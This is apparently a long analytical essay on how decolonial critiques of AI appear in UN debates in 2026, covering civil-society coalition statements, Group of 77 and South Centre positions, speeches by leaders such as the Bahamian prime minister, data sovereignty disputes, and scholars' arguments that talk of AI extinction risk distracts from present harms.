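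In its answers, dated 7 May, the Global Digital Justice Forum uses stronger language (*Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). It blames "data extractivism" and "technological colonialism", and accuses powerful countries of forcing developing ones into bad deals on digital trade. It also cites the International AI Safety Report as evidence that harm from AI is growing, so it doesn't treat everything from the safety field as a Western distraction.

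Neither coalition names a decolonial scholar. Almost everything they cite is an official document, such as a UN resolution, a human rights report or a treaty. This is weak evidence that they hadn't read the scholars, because the questionnaire allowed only 300 words per answer, and campaigners who want to persuade diplomats have good reason to quote texts that governments have already accepted.

### The joint statement

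The two coalitions issued a joint statement on 3 July 2026, three days before the Dialogue opened. CIPESA (2026) published the full text. The coalitions first argue that the way AI is developing "has consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". In their account, a few American and Chinese corporations dominate AI, while communities in the South supply badly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water and have no say in the result. They conclude that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and make five demands, the first of which is an end to "AI extractivism".

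The word "consolidated" implies that AI has strengthened an existing economic order. Couldry and Mejias claim instead that companies have begun to seize a new kind of resource. The older term "neocolonial" fits the coalitions' argument better. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, made it famous in a 1965 book about countries that were legally independent but whose economies were directed by foreigners.

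The coalitions say in their statement that the dominant companies control over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity. This is at least plausible, because the United States and China together have 90 percent in the scientific panel's figures, though those cover only large supercomputers. The coalitions also point out that these companies' market value exceeds the combined national income of many Southern countries. That comparison is misleading, because market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while national income covers a single year.

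APC posted the statement on the day of its release as *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), and Third World Network's news service covered it as the Dialogue opened. The news report, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026), contrasts American deregulation with China's stated vision of shared benefits. The joint statement does not draw this contrast and names Chinese companies alongside American ones.

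The potential audience was large. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. On 31 July the Forum, the Alliance and three other coalitions gave their own account of the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Among other things, they wanted the official summary to include a precautionary approach to AI and bans on some uses. One sentence in the report, on the rights of communities to manage shared data, comes word for word from the joint statement.

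The official summary came from the Dialogue's co-chairs. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short account from the UN's technology office (ODET), lists the four points on which they saw growing agreement. The points cover AI's promise and effects, unequal capacity, human rights and international cooperation.

| Text, all 2026 | Wording closest to the colonial critique |
|---|---|
| Global South Alliance, 30 April | Language models may perpetuate "colonial perspectives" |
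| Global Digital Justice Forum, 7 May | "technological colonialism"; "knowledge colonialism" |
| Joint statement, 3 July | "neocolonial structures of development" |
| Five coalitions, 31 July | Biased datasets "repeat old colonial patterns" |
| Co-chairs' four points | "persistent divides" |

The language grew milder as more people had to agree to it. The co-chairs did support building "capacity, not access alone", which the campaigners also wanted, but the scientific panel had made the same point two days before the joint statement came out. The co-chairs also stressed human rights, but the General Assembly had already put those on the Dialogue's agenda in 2025. There is therefore no clear sign that the campaigners changed the official position on these four points.

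### The older tradition

Developing countries made similar arguments at the UN long before anyone applied them to AI. In May 1974 the General Assembly adopted a declaration on a New International Economic Order. The declaration named "neo-colonialism" among the greatest obstacles to development, and called for technology transfer, supervision of multinational companies and each state's control over its own natural resources.

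The Global Digital Justice Forum's submission quotes a line from the UN's 2030 Agenda that dates back to that campaign. The Agenda, which governments adopted in 2015, affirms that every state has "full permanent sovereignty over all its wealth, natural resources and economic activity". This wording is almost unchanged from the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1974 by 120 votes to 6. APC says the Forum had earlier called for "a just international economic order based on the principle of digital non-alignment", a reference to the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of states that stayed out of both Cold War blocs.

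In the 1970s non-aligned governments also complained that a few Western agencies supplied most of the world's international news, so Africans often read about neighbouring countries in reports edited in London or Paris. They wanted a "new world information and communication order". A UNESCO commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride backed much of their case in 1980. Western governments and publishers objected that the plan would help states censor the press, and the dispute contributed to the American withdrawal from UNESCO at the end of 1984. The same objection applies today to governments that want control of data in the name of sovereignty.

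The fight over drug patents gave campaigners a success to copy. World Trade Organization rules in force since 1995 required most members to protect patents on medicines. In 2001, under heavy public pressure, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that allowed cheaper imports. Later that year, trade ministers meeting in Doha declared that the rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. Developing countries and groups such as Third World Network had pushed for this declaration together, and they later used similar arguments about digital trade. In October 2017, African governments at the WTO opposed new rules on electronic commerce because they wanted to keep their freedom to set their own policies. Couldry and Mejias published their first article on data colonialism in 2018.

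Scholars have also borrowed from diplomats. In 2020 Mejias called for a "Non-Aligned Technologies Movement" to resist data colonialism. The connection goes back to the late 1960s, when Quijano worked in Santiago for the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America, which Prebisch had led until 1963. Decolonial scholarship and the Group of 77's economic demands therefore have some common origins, and some of the ideas that scholars seem to have brought to the UN may have started there.

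### Telling inheritance from new influence

Similar wording is weak evidence that a delegate had read decolonial scholars, because it could also have come from the Group of 77's traditional positions. Suppose 9 in 10 delegates who had read the scholars would complain about dependence on foreign technology, and 8 in 10 who knew only the Group's positions would too. Someone who began with even odds that a delegate had read the scholars should raise them only to 9 to 8, or about 53 percent, after hearing the complaint.

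A demand that is rare in the older tradition would be stronger evidence that a delegate had read the scholarship. The 1974 texts gave states sovereignty over resources, so a delegate who wanted local communities to control their data even against the national government would be departing from them. If 3 in 10 delegates who had read the scholarship would make this demand, but only 1 in 30 other delegates would, hearing it should raise a 50 percent chance that the delegate had read the scholarship to 90 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would depend on the country. The delegate might also have learned the idea from Indigenous movements, which have demanded such rights for decades.

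Drafts of resolutions would be better evidence than speeches. If a phrase is missing from the first draft, appears in a campaign group's submission and is then in the second draft, the group probably helped get it included. Interviews with the negotiators could confirm this. A footnote to Couldry and Mejias in a UN report would show only that a staff member chose to cite them.

The sentence on community data rights passed from two coalitions to five in four weeks with no change in wording, so it can be used to test the campaigners' influence. If a government repeats it, or if it appears in the summary of the second Dialogue in May 2027, the campaigners will have a strong claim to have put it there.

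## How much of this language do developing countries use at the UN?

On 3 July 2026, two coalitions of campaign groups told the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that AI had consolidated "neocolonial structures of development". The Group of 77 and China addressed the same meeting a few days later and did not mention colonialism. Its members share many of the campaigners' complaints, but as a bloc they ask for money, technology and the freedom to set their own policies. A few leaders go further when they speak for themselves, especially the prime minister of the Bahamas.

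### What the Group of 77 said in January, May and July

At the first consultations on the Dialogue, on 13 January 2026, the Group of 77 made requests that could apply almost equally to vaccines or solar panels. It asked for "adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer", chiefly from developed countries, and wanted governments' priorities to be central to whatever the Dialogue produced.

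By 8 May 2026 the Group of 77 was using much sharper language. It complained that a small number of countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control data, computing power and technical skill. The word "mainly" is tactful, since the Group also speaks for China. The Group insisted that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI. It also warned that systems trained on a few languages could make cultures more alike, and asked for support for indigenous and local knowledge. Most of this is compatible with the arguments of Ricaurte and of Mohamed and colleagues.

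The Group's objection in the May statement to measures that "restrict technology flows" has little to do with decolonial scholarship. Decolonial scholars usually complain that foreign technology arrives on bad terms, not that countries can't get it. The Group named no country, but the passage fits American export controls on advanced chips, which have hit China hardest.

At the Dialogue in July 2026, the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It said the benefits would depend on whether developing countries had the infrastructure, capacities, financing, technology and policy space to take part. Policy space is a government's freedom to choose its own development and technology policies under international rules. The statement did not mention corporations, the North, mere consumers or indigenous knowledge. The Group had said in May that data was more than a commercial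 commodity, but in July it called data a "strategic resource" and asked for a larger part in the data economy.

The change may partly reflect the different settings. The May session was a detailed discussion in which the Group went through AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and technical effects one by one, so it had a reason to bring up culture. The July statement was its general address to the whole meeting. Still, the Group left these points out on the bigger occasion.

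One idea in the July statement goes beyond a request for aid. The Group said the next divide would increasingly be about who has the capacity to develop, govern and adapt technology. Png made a similar point in 2022, arguing that a seat at the table was not enough. But she wanted campaign groups and affected people to have that power too, whereas the Group wants member states to "remain at the centre".

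The South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, also spoke at the Dialogue. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) opens with almost the same phrase as the Group's, that AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. The similarity is unsurprising because the two bodies work closely together. The South Centre was blunter about dependence, warning that poorer countries could come to rely on foreign AI that companies had trained on those countries' data.

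Its remedy was to classify training data as a "sovereign resource", so that developing countries control how their national data "is mined" and share in the proceeds. This applies the old claim to sovereignty over copper and oil to data. The South Centre accepts continuous data collection but wants better terms for developing countries, whereas Couldry and Mejias object to the collection whoever profits from it. The South Centre also recommends open-source AI as a way to avoid "lock-in" to one company's products, which brings it closer to Kwet, the scholar who wrote about American control of software in South Africa.

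### "Colonisation by data"

"This is colonisation by data," Philip Davis, the prime minister of the Bahamas, told the General Assembly on 25 September 2026, adding that it "does not arrive with ships and flags". According to IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026), he argued that data had become the newest raw material in the world economy, an argument that an economist in the dependency tradition might also make. He also argued that platforms could take information from developing societies and give them back versions of their own identities that someone else had shaped, which is closer to Quijano's account of coloniality.

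Davis didn't need either tradition to reach the word "colonisation", because the Caribbean's history and a recent dispute with Washington made colonialism an obvious comparison. His speech was about power, and most of it had nothing to do with technology. In *National Statement by Prime Minister Philip Davis*, Davis (2026) said that the Caribbean had been "somebody's backyard" for 500 years and that nearly one in three people still lived under colonial rule when governments founded the UN in 1945. The Bahamian newspaper The Tribune (2026) reports that he also called for reparations for slavery and recalled how France made Haiti pay for its freedom from 1825. It adds that his government had just quarrelled in public with Washington over American undercover drug agents in the Bahamas, which he didn't mention.

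Davis had used this language before. Eyewitness News' *PM Davis Warns Against “Digital Colonialism” in Call for Caribbean Tech Sovereignty* reports that he opened a 2025 Caribbean telecommunications conference in Nassau by warning that the region might "exchange one form of colonialism for another" through digital dependence. According to Caribbean National Weekly's *Bahamas PM Philip Davis warns Caribbean countries of ‘digital colonization’*, he also told the audience that Caribbean nations could become "tenants in a house we do not own". He returned to this image in New York, where he told the Assembly that his ancestors had not broken their chains so that their children could become tenants.

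His fullest definition also dates from the Nassau conference. In The Tribune's *PM warns on threat of ‘digital colonisation’*, he says that digital colonisation concerns who decides what is true, who profits and who writes the rules, as well as who owns the infrastructure. His definition would serve as a short summary of the scholarly literature, except that it leaves out workers.

Prime Minister Davis's request is milder than his criticism. In September 2026 the Bahamas hosted a UN telecommunications forum, and Davis (2026), in *Prime Minister Davis's Remarks at the Opening Ceremony*, began with a lighthouse that Britain had built on a Bahamian cay. Nobody in the islands had requested it. Foreign shipping interests had petitioned for it, and it was first lit in 1863 to protect other people's ships. Later in the speech, Davis said he didn't want to put out the light but was "asking for the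 keys".

*Bahamas Prime Minister Calls on Small Island States to Reject “Sovereignty Discount”* (2026), from the Bahamas Office of the Prime Minister, reports Prime Minister Davis's argument that small countries face a "sovereignty discount" when they negotiate with no alternative supplier and no influence over technical standards. He proposed that small island states treat personal data as a protected national interest and gain more from it through skills, processing, investment and revenue. "We are not hostile to investment," he said, and foreign companies could keep owning cables as long as regulators could enforce conditions on them.

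This is a sensible bargaining position for a country of 400,000 people. The Tribune's *PM urges unity to confront top technology companies* (2026) reports that in November Davis went further, warning Commonwealth countries not to compete for technology investment by offering tax breaks and access to their citizens' data. Countries that sell the same commodity have long tried to stop each other from undercutting the price. Couldry and Mejias, who reject even payment for data, would probably see Davis's plan as a fairer version of what they oppose.

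Even the Bahamian government doesn't always talk this way. Two days before Davis's speech, The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reported that his innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, had asked for small islands to be included in global AI initiatives from the start, because access means little without the capacity to use the technology. His request was similar to the Group of 77's language.

### Tonga, Saint Lucia and Brazil

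Tonga told the Assembly that it wanted control over its national data. It warned that Pacific data, biodiversity and traditional knowledge must not feed technological advances that return little to island communities. The mention of biodiversity suggests that Tonga is extending the law on genetic resources to data. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognises states' rights over the genetic resources on their territory, and the Nagoya Protocol of 2010 added rules for sharing the benefits, including with communities whose traditional knowledge researchers use. Tonga asked for national control and for communities to benefit, but Indigenous data sovereignty goes further and requires community control.

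Tonga is also an eager user of AI. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) describes Tonga's plan for AI tools that let people deal with the state in their own language. Kanni Wignaraja, who heads the UN Development Programme's work in Asia and the Pacific, called such projects real wins "within a system the Pacific did not design".

Saint Lucia's prime minister, Philip J. Pierre, warned of a hierarchy in which a few corporations and powerful states control systems that everyone else uses, IANS reports. He used no colonial terms, but he mentioned corporations, which the Group of 77 had stopped doing by July.

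When Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva opened the Assembly's general debate in 2024, he made a related complaint that Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* summarises as a warning about "knowledge oligopolies". He also called for an emancipatory AI with the face of the Global South. His audience could take the speech as a call for liberation or for competition policy, because emancipation belongs to the political vocabulary of Quijano and Dussel and oligopoly is an economic term for a market with too few sellers.

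### How common are colonial terms?

AI has become one of the main subjects at the Assembly. At the end of the 2026 general debate, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised it, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the 194 delegations that spoke, and more than spoke about climate change. Digital Watch counted 39 speeches on AI in 2023, which fits the trend, though the two counts may use different rules.

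Nobody seems to have counted colonial terms in those speeches, though it would not be hard, since political scientists have already put decades of general debate speeches into a searchable collection. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* gathers the AI passages from 2023, but its compiler was interested in what leaders said about existential risk. Without a count, it is unclear who first spoke of data or AI as colonisation in the Assembly or the Security Council, and it may well not have been Davis.

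News reports allow a rough check. IANS covered what eight governments said about AI in September 2026, and only Davis used a colonial term. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes eleven governments, and none of the quotations contains such a term. Two governments appear in both articles, so together the articles show one government out of 17 using colonial language. Journalists chose these short extracts, and other leaders may have used colonial terms in passages that weren't quoted. But journalists like striking phrases, as IANS's headline shows, so their selection should, if anything, make colonial language look more common than it was.

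Developing countries most often spoke of a divide. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, said he didn't want today's digital divide to become tomorrow's AI divide, and Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said nearly the same. A government that describes a divide can ask for money and training to close it. Colonisation is a more awkward word because it implies a coloniser, and the government would be accusing the countries it is asking for help.

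Speakers did make the extraction argument in its most literal form, about minerals. Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, tied Africa's say over AI rules to its minerals and called for more "beneficiation", which means processing ore at home before exporting it. His demand clearly resembles the arguments of the dependency theorist Prebisch.

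Some governments criticised the AI risk agenda without referring to colonialism. On 21 September Finland and Norway launched an appeal for tighter control of the most advanced models, with the support of 22 leaders. Two days later Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, went further, telling the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Decolonial scholars also complain about who sets the agenda, but many would worry about Shettima's conclusion that Nigeria should have more AI sooner.

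Other developing countries welcomed the companies that the scholars criticise. One was El Salvador, which co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue with Estonia. In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, praised an agreement with Google under which pupils and teachers use Google Classroom every day on more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets that the state handed out. He also described a deal with Elon Musk that gives each public school pupil a free AI tutor from Musk's company xAI. Kwet would call these deals a clear case of digital colonialism, but Ulloa presented them as preparing a generation for the modern world. He also said a telemedicine service that uses AI had given 1.6 million consultations in its first six months. Many of those patients would otherwise have had a long journey to see a doctor, a benefit that critics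 of El Salvador's dependence on foreign firms also have to weigh.

### Which of the scholars' claims survive?

The table compares five claims from the scholarship with the leaders' speeches and the 2026 statements by the Group of 77 and the South Centre.

| Scholars' claim | Group statements | Single speeches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies extract data from daily life, which is wrong in itself | Data is a resource that states should control and use | Davis and Tonga mainly dispute the terms | Becomes a demand for a better share |
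| Companies underpay and harm data workers | Nothing on data work; the South Centre mentions effects on workers generally | Nothing in the reported speeches | Disappears |
| AI imposes one way of knowing | May: loss of languages, cultures and local knowledge | Davis on identity, Tonga on traditional knowledge | Survives in part |
| A few companies have too much power | May names corporations; July refers only to "the few" | Saint Lucia, Brazil, the Bahamas | Clearest in single speeches |
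| Poorer countries depend on foreign technology | In all of them, most bluntly from the South Centre | Common, for instance from the Maldives | Survives |

Dependence survives best, but it is also the oldest of the five claims, so its survival says little about the scholars' influence.

Data labour is the most surprising absence, because it has the best evidence and the workers live in the Group's own member states. One explanation is that UN bodies divide up the work, and governments had just dealt with platform labour in the ILO treaty of June 2026. Another is that many governments want the jobs, and those that compete for data work on price have little reason to complain at the UN about low pay. In December 2024 Kenya's president, William Ruto, said that outsourcing firms such as Sama had had real trouble in court, and promised that his government was changing the law so it wouldn't happen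 again.

The claim about data extraction changes the most. Scholars say that companies should collect less data, while governments say that they should get more of what companies collect. These positions can conflict, because a state that earns revenue from its citizens' data, as Davis proposes, has a reason to want more of it collected.

### What the evidence shows

None of these governments cites a decolonial scholar. In July the Group of 77 instead relied on the first report of the UN's scientific panel, which it said confirmed "many of the concerns consistently raised by developing countries". The report was an obvious choice because the Group wants the UN to lead on AI.

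The evidence on concentration is strong. By the panel's count, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, leaving a tenth for everyone else, including Europe and Japan. Those figures support the complaint about dependence, but most rich countries could make it too.

In November 2026 the panel published a second report, on capacity-building. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, gives its main figures:

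- About two billion people, or 24 percent of the world's population, were still offline in 2026.
- From April to June, 28.8 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, against 16.2 percent in the Global South.
- Models performed considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French.
- In the OECD, 83 percent of member countries had a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 percent required a risk assessment before deployment.

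The panel's count of people offline is better than the figure many speakers were using. Karim reports that Guterres said in July that a third of humanity was offline. That was close to the ITU's estimate for 2024, but it is nearly 800 million more people than the panel counts. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries. According to the OECD figures, most of them let public bodies deploy AI without first assessing the risks, so they aren't in a strong position to lecture anyone about safeguards.

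The usage gap is harder to interpret. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft had put the share of people using AI at 24.7 percent in the North and 14.1 percent in the South. If the measures are comparable, the gap grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, but the North's rate stayed at just under 1.8 times the South's. The Group of 77 would count a rise in the Southern rate to 28.8 percent as progress. Couldry and Mejias might count the same rise as several hundred million more people in data relations with a few foreign companies. Usage rates can't show which view is right because they measure how many people use AI but not the terms on which they use it.

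The panel's advice also falls short of what the Group asked for. The panel suggests that countries adapt existing technology to farming, health care, education and public services, and avoid the cost of building the most powerful models. This is surely right for most of the Group's members, since few could pay for a frontier model. But a ministry that adapts an American or Chinese model still depends on its maker, unless the model is open enough for the ministry to keep running it without the maker's consent. The panel also recommends testing models in local languages and dialects before officials use them, which would address some of the complaints about universal standards without relying on a theory of coloniality.

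### When states and companies use the critique

Most decolonial scholars want to protect communities and workers, but governments that make the argument present the nation as the victim and say the government should have control. In August 2026, the Bahamian economic affairs minister, Jerome Fitzgerald, warned of a new era of "digital colonisation" unless governments take greater control of data, infrastructure and AI (The Tribune, *Fitzgerald urges Caribbean to seize digital sovereignty*, 2026). India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the Assembly in September that each nation has the right to shape its own AI ecosystem, but neither his position nor Fitzgerald's gives citizens any protection against the state.

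Companies can use the critique too. In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, India's richest man, spoke at a business summit in Gujarat with Prime Minister Narendra Modi present. He said that Gandhi had led a movement against political colonisation and that India now needed one against "data colonisation". He wanted Indians to own and control Indian data, rather than companies, especially global ones. Ambani's company, Reliance, runs the mobile network Jio, which already had more than 250 million customers. Rules that kept data in India would have handicapped Reliance's American rivals.

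The next year Facebook and Google together paid about $10 billion for nearly 18 percent of Jio's parent company. Ambani kept control, so he didn't strictly contradict himself. His version of the argument allowed Jio to collect the data and evidently allowed Facebook and Google to be partners, but all three companies would be in the wrong under Couldry and Mejias's version.

In *Data Sovereignty, of Whom?* (2019), the Indian researchers Anja Kovacs and Nayantara Ranganathan warned that India's talk of sovereignty over data could strengthen the government and Indian companies without giving Indians themselves more control. The government had just published a draft policy on electronic commerce that treated Indians' data as a national asset, held in trust by the state. Kovacs and Ranganathan objected to treating data as a resource at all, because they saw it as so closely tied to people's bodies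 and lives that whoever controls the data has power over the person.

Later events support their warning. India's 2023 data protection law lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds that include the sovereignty of India. Officials can therefore use the sovereignty that the state claimed on its people's behalf to take a protection away from them.

Defenders of digital sovereignty reply, with good reason, that a weak state can't protect anyone. In 2023 Worldcoin kept scanning irises in Kenya after the country's data commissioner told it to stop, and it deleted the scans only after a Kenyan court ordered it to. No community group could have done that alone. But sovereignty helped Kenyans because they could also use the law against their own state. Campaigners had to bring the case, and they won it on individual rights that bind the Kenyan government too.

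Meera Nanda, an Indian historian of science, makes a more fundamental criticism in *Postcolonial Theory and the Making of Hindu Nationalism* (2025), arguing that academics who treated science, secularism and universal reason as Western impositions gave the Hindu right a respectable vocabulary. Modi has called on Indians to remove every trace of the colonial mindset. In *India, that is Bharat* (2021), the lawyer J. Sai Deepak took the concept of coloniality, which the Latin American school had applied to European empires, and applied it to Muslim as well as British rule in India. His argument has implications for Muslims, India's largest religious minority.

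Nanda's argument also applies to AI, though she isn't writing about it. Suppose outside researchers found that a police system in an Indian state flagged Muslims more often than Hindus. A minister could quote decolonial scholars on "universal notions of harm" to dismiss the researchers' definition of fairness as a Western import.

Decolonial scholars can answer that Hindu nationalism is much older than their theories. V. D. Savarkar published its founding text in 1923, decades before universities taught postcolonial theory, so the theory didn't create the movement. They can also say that Quijano opposed ranking people by birth, and that a government which ranks its citizens by religion uses his term while rejecting his argument. Both replies are fair, but they don't fully answer Nanda, who is concerned with what the theory makes easier to say. If scholars teach that a standard is suspect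 because it came from Europe, they need some other ground for objecting when a nationalist rejects it. Png partly supplies one by asking whether people in the place where a harm occurs have any power over the outcome, a question that applies to a government in Delhi as much as to a company in California.

### The 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact

States will next argue about the whole of digital policy when they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The president of the General Assembly appoints the diplomats who run the review, and Schoemaker, who works on digital technology at a United Nations University research centre, thinks its scope may be decided before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January. The review could check only progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, or it could also examine the many arrangements that have formed around the Compact, such as the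 World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members, and Pax Silica, an American-led effort to coordinate the AI supply chain.

These clubs choose their own members. A country with minerals or a large market can bargain its way in, but others have to accept computing power and standards on someone else's terms. Schoemaker calls this "dependency with better access". The phrase also describes the risk in the Group of 77's own programme, since the Group could get all the infrastructure and training it asks for and still have no say over the systems.

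He recommends several changes that would give poorer states more influence without creating a new institution. The UN could pay for experts and travel, because some governments can't afford to send anyone to the talks or don't have the staff to form a position. States could also review each other's digital policies, as they already do with human rights. And somebody should assess the quality and origin of the data used in AI systems, which three separate bodies now discuss but nobody examines as a whole. This assessment would give governments a practical reason to ask where training data comes from and who labelled it.

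The proposed Global Fund for AI would have $3 billion, while private companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. A fund of that size could train officials and rent computing time, but it couldn't make many countries independent of foreign suppliers.

The review is unlikely to produce stronger language. States adopted the Compact by consensus in 2024, and if they handle the review the same way, including Davis's phrase "colonisation by data" would require the agreement of the countries where the largest AI companies are based. Such language is more likely to come out of the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, because its co-chairs can summarise what delegates said without every government's agreement.

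## Which scholars reject catastrophic AI risk, and are their reasons good?

Nigeria's vice-president dismissed other people's fear of AI when he told the General Assembly that his country would not surrender its technological future to "paranoia". Some scholars who also dismiss this fear say that talk of extinction distracts governments from harm AI already does, or that the idea comes from a discredited tradition. Others say that AI can't do what it would have to do to cause such a catastrophe, or that for many peoples the catastrophe has already come. Most of them don't say that AI could never cause a catastrophe, and one of the best-known critics thinks that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

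### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2023 she described the story of AI as an existential threat as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Abeba Birhane has made similar complaints. Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that prophecies of doom, like promises of utopia, help a few companies justify their control of the technology.

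*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the complaint in colonial terms. It accepts that nobody should dismiss existential risk entirely, but asks why that risk should rank first. It also repeats an earlier charge that rich countries' talk of existential risk draws investment into the digital economy "with colonial injustices as collaterals".

The argument goes roughly like this:

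1. Money, research time and political attention for AI's dangers are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of them away from harm that AI is already doing.
3. Present harm deserves them more, because it is certain and extinction is speculative.
4. So people should spend less on extinction and talk about it less.

All of this could be true and AI could still kill everyone. The argument is about priorities, and most of it depends on the second premise, which researchers can test.

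Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they sounded alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

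The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The p-value is the chance of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
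| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only the impact rating in May fell, and after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for multiple tests, the drop just missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance. They were right to adjust, because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass an unadjusted test by luck. The drop didn't recur in June, but half the May sample was British and the June sample was entirely American, so the June result doesn't rule out an effect in Britain.

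Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. That is a strange way to rate extinction, and suggests they weren't using the impact scale to compare the size of disasters.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple claim about newspaper readers. They are much weaker evidence about the people Gebru had in mind, who run companies and governments. A survey participant can rate two dangers ten each, but a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. Having people read five headlines once also doesn't test the effect of years of coverage, and nobody has run the experiment in Nairobi or Manila. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also separates the effect on readers from the effect on funding, expertise and regulation, which it treats as an open question.

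Some evidence on institutions exists, and it is mixed. In Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, safety didn't grow at the expense of ethics. Experts' worries are also spread widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 percent chose the top category, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent.

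On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. One member of the group works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so their examples need checking. The California example is out of date, because Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk in September 2025. But he signed another on companion chatbots the following month, so California still offers little sign that legislation on catastrophic risk displaces legislation on present harms.

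The distraction argument looks strongest on funding. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says that the American funder Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme also placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who went on to help lead the Senate's work on AI. This is clear evidence of influence, but showing distraction would also require knowing where the money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy also pays for malaria nets, so it might not have given the money to AI ethics.

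Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously. Their more interesting objection is to how longtermists rank those risks. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, and many of them multiply the chance of extinction by the number of people who would never live. Here is that calculation with invented probabilities, assuming 8 billion people alive today and 100 trillion in the future.

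| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected future lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 100 million |

If future people count as much as people alive today, extinction outranks almost every other problem, even at a probability of one in a million. Loi and colleagues object to this. If future people don't count at all, the ranking depends on the probability. At one in 100, extinction would still be among the largest dangers in the world, but at one in a million it would be a smaller danger than many diseases. So a critic who cares only about people alive today can't dismiss the risk just by calling it speculative. The critic needs to estimate how likely extinction is, which depends on what AI can do.

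### The TESCREAL argument

In a 2024 *First Monday* paper attacking the idea's history, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks, are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, these values still carry racism, classism and ableism, and the people who hold them use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their thesis.

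The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements:

- *Transhumanism* aims to enhance the human body and mind radically through technology.
- *Extropianism* was the first organised transhumanist movement, prominent in the early 1990s.
- *Singularitarianism* expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people.
- *Cosmism*, in its modern form, adds settling space and re-engineering the universe.
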